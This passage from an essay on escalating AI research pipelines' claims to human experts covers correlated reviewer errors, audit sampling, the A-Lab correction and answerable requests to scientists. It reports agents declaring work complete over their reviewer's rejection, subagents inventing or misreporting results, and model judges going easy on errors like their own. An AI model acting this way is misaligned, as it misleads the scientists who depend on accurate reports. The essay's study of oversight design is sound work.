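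Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' probabilities into account. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models judged the answers of 39 others and gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A reviewer agent may therefore be too lenient with an analysis agent that has the same weaknesses, even if a different company built it.

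Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed.

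These figures show how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which would leave the error undetected, but not how often both are wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, only the second rate matters, because two wrong models always give the same answer. Models that have little else in common can also choose the same wrong answer when it seems plausible.

#### Newer models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the closest match to the invented example. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a known right choice. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.47 in the example, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

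The researchers convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three models the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula describes how much statistical information the verdicts contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Choosing reviewers from different companies didn't help much. Among the leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), it was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. In a pipeline that escalates every dispute, adding them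 would expose some errors that the leading models share, but would also send the scientist many claims that the leading models had judged correctly.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On 29 of those items, they all gave the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to notice. Overall, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. However, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, and on some items an answer marked wrong may be a defensible reading.

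AI models can share quite specific misconceptions about science. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models is often a useful sign of correct reasoning, but it also examines six problems on which all four models in its panel agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of these were grading mistakes, because the agreed answer was correct but in a different format. Of the other four, one was a physics problem in which all the models made the same assumption about an accelerating phase and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. More arithmetic checks wouldn't have caught this error, because the models had set up the problem incorrectly. In a chemistry problem, all four named the right product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

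### Two models reading the same study

Systematic reviews can be used to test the criterion in real research. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question. Normally, two people independently record the same details from each study and then compare their records. Several groups have replaced the two people with language models.

*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, to extract 23 details from publications about 10 clinical trials. In the test set, the models agreed on 342 answers, or 87 per cent, and 94 per cent of the shared answers were right. On the 49 disputed answers, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41 per cent of the time and Claude 50 per cent.

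Disagreement was a good warning sign here. The disputes made up 13 per cent of the answers but contained more than half of each model's errors. The remaining errors, about 20, were in answers the models agreed on. The two models can't both be right when they disagree, so the figures imply that neither was right in about 9 per cent of the disputes. A person settling a dispute therefore needs to read the publication instead of just picking one of the two answers.

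Sanlier and colleagues' study of brain-imaging articles used newer models and shows how accuracy rises with agreement:

| Agreement among four models | Items | Shared answer right, exact wording | Shared answer right in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four match | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three match | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two match, the others differ | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Each model was right in meaning on 80 to 83 per cent of all items, so unanimous answers were clearly more reliable than any single model's. But 43 unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about 2 items in the whole study.

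Agreement was also a much weaker sign of accuracy on difficult details. Judged by exact wording, unanimous answers were right 96.6 per cent of the time for simple details, 73.2 per cent for those of medium difficulty and 38.1 per cent for the most complex, which concerned the studies' methods. The last figure covers only 21 items, because the models rarely all agreed on such details. Sanlier and colleagues recommend accepting unanimous answers only for simple details and leaving the complex ones to people.

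They also estimate that accepting all unanimous answers and quickly checking those where three models matched would cut reviewers' work by about 59 per cent. They assumed, without timing any reviewers, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review.

Two models can also leave out the same thing. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 details from eight studies of knee surgery. Both models were fully right on 315. Of the other 69, both gave an incomplete answer to 28 and a wrong answer to 15, so the models differed in accuracy on only 26. The paper's headline result is that at least one model was fully right on 95.1 per cent of details, but its breakdown adds up to 339 of 384, or 88.3 per cent.

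All of these studies concern disputes over facts, which a person can usually settle by opening the article. They are good evidence that disagreement helps to find copying errors, but we can learn less from them about disputes over evidence, such as the choice between gene A and gene B.

### When agents give in to each other

Reviewer agents often see and discuss each other's comments. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also remove the disagreement that would have triggered review by a scientist.

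In the clinical-trial study, each model saw and criticised the other's answer after the first round. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed answers, and accuracy rose from 41 and 50 per cent to 76 per cent. But at that rate about 6 of the 25 new agreements were wrong, and those 6 would no longer reach a person under a rule that escalates only disputes.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale with the three reviewers and 1,000 claims. Suppose their errors are independent and the outvoted agent always gives in. All 270 disputes disappear, with 243 settled on the right verdict and 27 on the wrong one. Each agent's accuracy rises from 90 to 97.2 per cent, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see a success. But the 28 wrong verdicts that remain are all unanimous, so none reaches a scientist.

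A majority vote also closes disputes, but without any discussion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of them, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. An expert who saw the minority answers might have spotted the right ones that the vote discarded.

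An agent should change its verdict when it gets new evidence. For example, the Critic should drop its objection about duplicate patients if a rerun finds none, but not merely because the Defender replies confidently.

The experiments in *Unanimously Wrong* support this distinction. The researchers returned to questions on which all eight answers had agreed and gave the model documents containing evidence against the agreed answer. The majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of cases where it had been right. Most of the wrong answers therefore stayed the same even with the evidence. When the researchers told the model to play devil's advocate without giving it new evidence, none of 746 agreed answers changed.

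Some models change their answers much more easily than others. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, abandoned up to 28.3 per cent of its correct agreed answers and 54.2 per cent of its wrong ones when it was given the opposing documents.

A simple safeguard is to collect each reviewer's verdict before it sees any of the others, and to base escalation on those first verdicts. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used this method to select its papers. A DeepSeek model and a Mistral model each assessed every title and abstract without access to the other's answers, and their disagreements went into a queue for human review. The review still warns against treating the models' agreement as independent evidence that they were right. Separate verdicts prevent one model's answer from influencing the other's,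 but both models can still make the same mistake.

### When the author agent judges the dispute

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents gave too much weight to a lenient reviewing tool, which shows what can happen when an agent judges a dispute about its own work. In this method, which the researchers call a *shadow evaluation*, the agent works on a question from an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

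One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives is no longer the kind it can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each with a budget of $3,000 for model use, plus computing credits. It could consult four automated reviewers: a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and three outside tools.

One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the other reviewers raised serious objections, such as that results depended on a single run. The reviewers disagreed about what the evidence showed, and the agents had no external check that could settle the dispute. In their final reports, the agents cited the favourable verdict as important context and answered the objections mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly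 after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The human authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Both liked the agents' literature reviews and found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But David Africa, who co-wrote the persona paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and thought the results came from decisions made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

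The automated reviewers had already raised many of the same points. For example, both the human expert and the agent's own reviewer complained that the persona paper used hand-picked traits. The automated reviews listed such flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents could do the engineering but lacked the judgement to see when a problem needed a new approach. A geneticist in the agents' place might have identified the fatal objection in a few minutes.

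The evidence is limited because it covers only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

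In the same runs, the researchers found five cases in which subagents had invented or misreported results. More encouragingly, the main agent caught all five because it had instructions to double-check the subagents' work. In these cases, the main agent was checking other agents' reports, and the disputes were about facts.

#### Who may close a dispute

An agent whose task is to finish a paper gets closer to finishing each time it treats an objection as answered. It should therefore not be the one to decide whether its reviewers' dispute is settled. A pipeline can put that into practice with a few rules:

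1. The pipeline stores each reviewer's first verdict where the author agent can't change it.
2. A separate process sorts the dispute into one of the four kinds and sends disputes over facts to an external check, whose result closes them.
3. The author agent can revise its work and reply to objections, but can't mark them as resolved.
4. An objection that no check can settle stays open until the reviewer withdraws it in response to new evidence or a scientist decides.

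Under these rules, the dispute about gene B would stay open even if the analysis agent rewrote its report and quoted the Defender's approval. In the AI co-mathematician, by contrast, the coordinator of the work under review is the one that can escalate a stalled review.

These rules can easily produce too many escalations. A reviewer that never recommends acceptance, like the agents' own reviewer in the shadow evaluations, would keep every paper in dispute and fill the scientist's queue. To rank the open disputes, the pipeline needs data on how often each reviewer's objections turn out to be justified.

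## Questions for experts even when the systems are confident and agree

A question can need a scientist's review even when a pipeline has no open disputes. Suppose the analysis agent is 99 per cent confident in gene A, both reviewer agents agree, and the next step is to give volunteers a drug that blocks the gene. Few people would want the pipeline to go ahead without asking anyone. Some criteria for escalation therefore depend on the question rather than on the system's doubts. They apply when a mistake would do severe or permanent harm, when the claim is far from anything the system was tested on, or when somebody has to judge how important a result is or how much risk is acceptable.

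### Harm that nobody can undo

The deferral rule already takes severity into account through L. With p at 1 per cent and L at 20 hours, an hour of careful review isn't worthwhile. If the wrong claim would lead to a failed drug trial that wastes 20,000 hours, the same review avoids 160 hours of expected loss.

At such stakes, the exact probability of an error, p, hardly matters. A reviewer who misses 20 per cent of errors is worth asking whenever p is above 1 in 16,000, and no confidence score is accurate enough to show that p is lower than that. The operators may as well leave p out of the rule and send every step of this kind to a person.

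It also matters whether a mistake can be reversed. A wrong entry in a gene database does damage until somebody corrects it, but an injury to a volunteer may be permanent. Waiting for a review takes time but leaves open the choice to proceed or not.

A rule based on consequences is easy to write because it can name the next action. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group, describes a fixed checkpoint of this kind in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. He says drug companies are converging on a rule that a person must look at a language model's output before it goes to a regulatory agency.

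Gusev and Bernal Neira also want fields to demand more evidence where failure would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. They add that some results are dangerous because they are correct. A correct finding about how a virus could spread more easily would pass every check for errors, so a pipeline that escalates only possible mistakes would never send it to a human expert.

### Outside the tested range

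Developers can validate parts of a pipeline that have a fixed task, such as a database search or an image analysis. Lotz and Wenzel point out that the agent's choice of parts and inputs remains unvalidated. Every program in the gene pipeline may pass its tests even if the agent applies liver data to a question about the brain, and this error may not lower the agent's confidence.

Operators can list what the tests covered, such as tissues and kinds of variant, and escalate claims that fall outside the list. This would escalate most research if applied literally, since new results are often unlike anything in a test set. A more workable rule is to send a scientist the first claims in each new area and stop once enough have turned out right.

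### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

This problem arose publicly at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how software plans the lab's experiments, robots carry them out and software interprets the results. The abstract, as reproduced by the literature service QxMD, reports 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

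After each synthesis, the laboratory directs X-rays at the powder to find out what it has made, and records a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. In a method called *Rietveld refinement*, software adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that this is hard to automate fully because the standard measure of fit can give a wrong model a good score or a correct model a bad one. Expert crystallographers therefore inspect the plotted pattern by eye before they accept a fit.

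Outside experts Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the A-Lab's identifications and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they questioned the reliability of the automated refinement and objected that the work had neglected *compositional disorder*. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real powder two elements can share the same positions, and the result is often a compound that chemists already know.

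Software can easily miss disorder in a crystal structure. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), powder X-ray data can reveal disorder only if the analyst fits both ordered and disordered models. A program that tries only the ordered model may find a good fit and report success even when the material is disordered.

The A-Lab team replied with a correction. Szymanski and colleagues, in their *Author Correction* (2026), made three main changes:

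- They had called the compounds "novel" because they were new to the prediction platform, which doesn't necessarily mean new to science. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".
- They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. For the other four, X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive.
- They removed one compound from the discussion because they had included it in the training data by mistake.

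The corrected total is 36 compounds from 57 targets, and the re-analysis supports most of the automated identifications. The original team did the re-analysis, but outside reviewers assessed it, so it is stronger evidence than a simple restatement would have been. The claim to have made materials new to science was not upheld.

Better X-ray software could have helped with only part of this. Whether a powder contains the target compound depends on the evidence, and the four inconclusive cases need a different kind of measurement. A compound's novelty depends on what "new" means, and a solid-state chemist reading the draft could have asked to whom the compounds were new. At an hour per pattern, checking all 41 would have taken about one working week, which seems reasonable for a claim of this importance.

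It is still hard to establish whether a compound is new, because it may be missing from the main database of crystal structures but appear in an old paper. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* describes a study in which Prein and colleagues made seven of 16 target compounds from databases, six of which had already appeared in the literature. In another case, chemists had as early as 1971 made a disordered form of a compound that an AI model later proposed.

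Some laboratories now have an expert check every result. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a study of 240 syntheses, software identified the compounds in each product, and a diffraction specialist then validated all the results, including by checking them against alternative fits. A laboratory that produces thousands of powders a month would probably have to check only a sample.

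### Correct proofs, wrong question

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, experts need to review results, because a valid proof can answer a different question from the one intended. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects in a database. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, on 700 problems that the database listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them.

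The AI first picked out the answers that might be correct. The researchers then examined those and sent 27 of them to specialists in the relevant fields.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers on which people reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

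More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong, so the AI check let through many ordinary errors. The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point are harder for a pipeline to detect. For example, a problem's wording might accidentally allow a trivial case that Erdős would have ruled out. A proof that uses this case is valid, so high confidence in it is reasonable, and a second model given the same wording may well agree. A mathematician who knows the field would see immediately that something is wrong.

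A formal proof checker doesn't remove the problem, because if the formal statement is based on the same misreading, the checker will certify an answer to the wrong question.

The 13 remaining answers still needed a search of the literature. Earlier papers contained solutions to eight of these problems. The other five solutions seemed to be new and autonomous. The researchers had first counted six, but reclassified one as a rediscovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of autonomous solutions at four. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without identifying it as someone else's.

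*From Solvers to Research* (2026) rightly objects to treating 13 in 700 as the system's success rate, because the 13 include results found in the literature as well as solutions, and nobody independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The published stages also reveal little about correct answers that the AI check may have discarded, because people graded only the answers it passed.

### Which results matter

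Feng and colleagues think the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. So a solution can be new and correct but still of little interest, and no proof checker will detect that.

A mathematician can select problems that are mathematically interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem. The selection depended on one person's judgement, and another mathematician might have chosen differently.

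Lotz and Wenzel think that agents can find gaps in research and rank them by feasibility, but that predefined criteria can't determine how much a gap matters to patients, a field or society. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that if anyone can hand a question to an AI with a prompt, researchers may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which would be fruitful.

An expert's judgement of whether a result is important is a different kind of evidence from her judgement of whether a proof is correct. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that experts disagree about importance, and suggest comparing their judgements with later outcomes, such as whether others used or replicated a result. In the gene example, a cardiologist might put gene A first because heart disease is common, while a paediatrician might prefer a gene behind a rare childhood illness. A pipeline that asks only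 one of them will get a confident answer and may treat it as the whole field's view.

### How much risk to accept

Even if everyone agrees that p is 1 per cent, they may disagree about whether 1 per cent is low enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid this decision. His argument concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis:

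1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. He compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The drug claim needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill someone.

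The deferral rule leads to the same conclusion. If no reviewer is available, accepting a claim loses less on average than discarding it when p is below G ÷ (L + G), where G is the loss from discarding a correct result. Raising L from 20 hours to 990 while G stays at 10 lowers this limit from one third to 1 per cent. The data about gene A can help estimate p, but they can't determine how to weigh an injured patient against a treatment that arrives a year late.

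In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act, because one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals. A level of safety that is enough for animals may not be enough for children, so a scientist can't suit both uses by simply "accepting" that the batch is safe.

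Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 97 per cent is the right figure, and has had to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists take such risks long before they have a final hypothesis to accept. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumours to help determine whether dioxin causes cancer, and they disagreed about how to classify borderline slides. Counting those slides as tumours raises the chance of a false alarm about dioxin, while counting them as harmless raises the chance of missing a danger. Any probability later calculated from the data depends on these choices.

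Jeffrey's division of labour can work for a pipeline's final result if the probability it reports is well calibrated. The pipeline reports a probability for the claim about gene A, and the people who run the drug trial decide whether that probability is good enough. This division is much harder to apply during a run. Agents have to accept thousands of smaller claims, such as which patients count as having heart disease, before they can go on to the next step, and they can't stop to ask about each one.

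The operators can instead make some of these decisions in advance. They can state how many missed cases they would accept to avoid one false alarm, and have the pipeline repeat the analysis with the borderline patients counted each way. If gene A ranks first every time, how those patients are counted doesn't affect the answer. If the answer changes, a person should decide, though perhaps not the geneticist. She can explain how likely each error is, but the people who would bear the consequences, or who answer for them, have a better claim to decide how much risk to take.

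### Audit samples

The weakness of all these criteria is that somebody has to think of them in advance. A rule about drug trials doesn't catch an error in a routine table, and a list of tested tissues doesn't help if the mistake is in a liver gene. Auditing a random sample of accepted claims can find such errors because every claim has the same chance of review.

In the earlier example, three reviewers with shared errors gave 858 unanimous verdicts, 50 of them wrong. If a scientist checks 60 of the unanimous verdicts at random, her sample will contain about 3.5 wrong ones on average, and has about a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. She doesn't need to know about the missing liver data to catch the errors it caused.

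A sample with no errors is informative too. If a share e of all accepted claims is wrong, the chance of drawing n claims at random without meeting an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Someone who checks 300 claims and finds no errors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of claims checked.

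The last column of the table assumes one hour of review per case and a geneticist who has 12 hours a week.

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 5 years |

The required sample hardly depends on how many claims the pipeline has accepted, so 300 cases are enough for 10,000 claims or for a million. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many cases. If the geneticist finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and if she finds three, to about 2.6 per cent. If she misses 20 per cent of errors, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent.

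Sampling could reduce the backlog in mathematics. About half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. If each took three working days to check, checking all of the roughly 360 unverified manuscripts would take about 1,080 days. Checking a random sample of 60 would take 180 days. If the sample contained no errors, it would suggest an error rate below about 5 per cent, but it would not show where any errors were among the other 300.

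An audit can't replace the rule about severe harm, because even a low error rate leaves some wrong claims, and one of them might be the basis for a drug trial.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts audit random samples of the claims agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then move a type of result from human to agent review once audits show that agents judge it at least as well as people do, and move it back if a later audit shows otherwise. A sample of 300 claims can go out of date before the expert finishes checking it, so smaller, more frequent samples are often better.

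A system that selects its own escalations can also withhold them, so a separate process should draw the sample.

### What a human reviewer adds

An audit like this treats the expert's verdict as the standard for judging the agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira question whether a human has any special claim to that role. "Nothing a reviewer contributes comes from being human," they write. They accept that people currently offer two things that agents lack, but think that other arrangements could supply both:

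- *Independence.* A human reviewer's errors overlap less with those of an AI author. A reviewer model from another developer, with no shared context and instructions to look for faults, reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.
- *Accountability.* A human who approves flawed work can lose her reputation. An agent has none to lose, but auditors can measure its error rate, which may be better evidence than a reputation that nobody checks.

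Gusev and Bernal Neira also compare agents with how human reviewers actually perform. Human reviewers miss most of the errors that researchers insert into papers to test them, agree only weakly with one another and improve little with training. In their own project, agents found every known error before any person had read the work. But people didn't review the same material independently, so the project doesn't show that agents review better.

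This argument is strongest for questions with a right answer. If an agent and a geneticist judge the same gene claims and experiments later show which claims were right, researchers can compare the two error rates directly. The argument is weaker for choosing what to study, where there is still little evidence about agents.

#### Do agents choose good experiments?

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can choose worthwhile experiments. Six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model worked once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked the experiments. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three other AI models judged the results.

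Of the 415 proposed experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents' top choice was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15).

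The agents were therefore better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing among them. If scientists choose better than agents, this would favour having a scientist choose from an agent's list. Kanke's study can't show whether they do, because it had no human participants. All the verdicts came from AI models, two of which were also among the six the study tested. These judges tended to rank obvious experiments higher, so they may have undervalued unusual ones. Kanke suggests giving agents and human researchers the same budget for experiments, which would allow that comparison.

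Scientists already share the choice of research questions with AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but when developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The study comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and covers only people who had signed up for its plan for researchers. It did not assess whether the resulting questions were good.

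#### Who answers for the result

Responsibility is another reason for human review, and it applies even if people are no better at finding errors. In *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports on an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system's error harms someone and no person is clearly responsible. Gusev and Bernal Neira partly agree, since they think responsibility for acting on a review has to stay with a person or an institution.

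Lotz and Wenzel also leave responsibility with humans, but add that only someone who can check a result can be responsible for it. If the geneticist can't follow the analysis behind gene A, naming her as the responsible person doesn't protect patients. Either the pipeline has to give her something she can check, or the institution has to take responsibility for relying on other safeguards.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute that also builds AI tools for science, asked 17 scientists where they would welcome agents and what safeguards they would need. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several interviewees check AI answers against the original publications. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them. It also argues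 that a technically correct result may be unsuitable for science if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it or if the agent read confidential files without permission. Checking only the final answer would miss both problems.

The interviews are evidence of what these scientists want, but they don't measure whether human review improves results. The group had only 17 scientists and came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that they didn't agree on one boundary for acceptable use. A pipeline therefore can't take an escalation rule directly from the interviews.

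Some concerns would remain even if an AI agent never made an error. One interviewee doubted that a correct result is enough if the researcher has learned nothing from it. Another, an early-career biologist, limits AI use while acquiring skills to teach to future students. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute distinguishes the shared practice of science from what a computational system does.

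Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that a field may keep people involved even where agents judge as well as people do, for example because people need to understand results to steer the field. They ask only that the field call this a policy, give its reason and reconsider it if the reason no longer holds.

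## Turning an open dispute into a question a scientist can settle

After an escalation rule picks out the dispute about gene A, the pipeline has to select what to show the geneticist. If it sends her everything it has recorded, or only its conclusion, she will have a hard time finding a mistake.

### Too much and too little

The full record is usually too long for an expert to check. If the gene pipeline ran 42,000 lines of code, like an average Kosmos run, and the geneticist could read 1,000 lines an hour, she would need 42 hours to check a claim that would waste 20 hours if wrong. Under the deferral rule, that review isn't worthwhile even if the claim is certain to be wrong and she never misses an error.

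Evidence can also be hard to find even when it is in the record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, researchers planted false statements in the reports of several AI research systems and gave AI auditors the full records. One report gave the coverage of a colour band in a star survey as 58.7 per cent instead of 44.3. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value. In another report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

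Outside reviewers often lack a full record of a run. Ding and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the 24 runnable systems in their survey release code, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

Sending only the conclusion saves reading time, but the scientist may see that something is wrong without being able to tell why. Wang and Wang (2026) studied this problem in *The Observability Gap*, using a coding agent that built 3D scenes. Each scene had to show a house surrounded by two or three trees and one or two cars. A human evaluator looked only at the finished picture and told the agent what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if every object was present, stood on the ground, overlapped nothing and had a plausible size.

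The researchers tried three levels of instruction, from a general goal to named algorithms, with ten runs each. None of the 30 runs succeeded. In the clearest case, the agent went round in a circle:

1. The agent's code treated the ground as an object to avoid. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it timed out, and the picture had no trees or cars.
2. The evaluator reported missing objects. The agent rewrote the code but left the house out of the collision check, so other objects overlapped with it.
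3. The evaluator reported the overlap. The agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and the program timed out again.

The evaluator's comments were correct each time. But different faults in the code can produce the same picture, so describing the picture doesn't identify the fault. Wang and Wang call this the *observability gap*. In three further tests, they added one instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the collision check. In all three, the agent then produced a correct scene within three feedback cycles.

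This supports the researchers' explanation, but the study had only one evaluator, one task and one family of models, and the researchers stopped the unsuccessful groups after two cycles. They already knew the fault when they wrote the extra instruction, so the tests don't show whether an evaluator with more information would have found it.

Wang and Wang suggest showing the evaluator a few facts about the run, such as how often the program rejected a position or timed out. In the gene example, a useful fact might be that one table has no liver data for gene B. Without that fact, the geneticist could doubt the claim about gene A but couldn't say what the pipeline should fix.

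A pipeline can pass on such facts only if its code records them. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) compared code written by AI agents with human-written code from 10 open-source and 8 industrial systems. The agents were better at putting log messages in the right places than at recording the information needed to diagnose a failure, and guidance on logging helped only marginally. Operators should therefore specify before a run which facts the pipeline must record.

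### What an answerable request contains

A scientist can answer a question without reading the whole record if the request gives her five things:

- the exact claim, worded so that it could turn out to be false
- the point of dispute, and what the reviewers agree on
- the evidence on each side
- the checks the pipeline has run, and those it left out and why
- what the pipeline will do after each possible answer

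Here is such a request for the gene example, with an invented time for the experiment:

| Part | Request to the geneticist |
|---|---|
| Claim | The variant raises the risk of coronary heart disease by making gene A more active in the liver. |
| Point of dispute | Does the variant act through gene A, gene B or both? The reviewers agree that carriers have higher rates of heart disease. |
| Evidence for gene A | Gene A is more active in the livers of carriers, and its signal is stronger than gene B's. |
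| Evidence for gene B | The variant also raises the activity of gene B, which lies next to gene A. |
| Checks run | No patient appears twice. A separate database links the variant to both genes. The test for a shared genetic cause is positive for both. |
| Check not run | Switching off each gene in liver cells. The pipeline has no laboratory, and an outside one would need about three months. |
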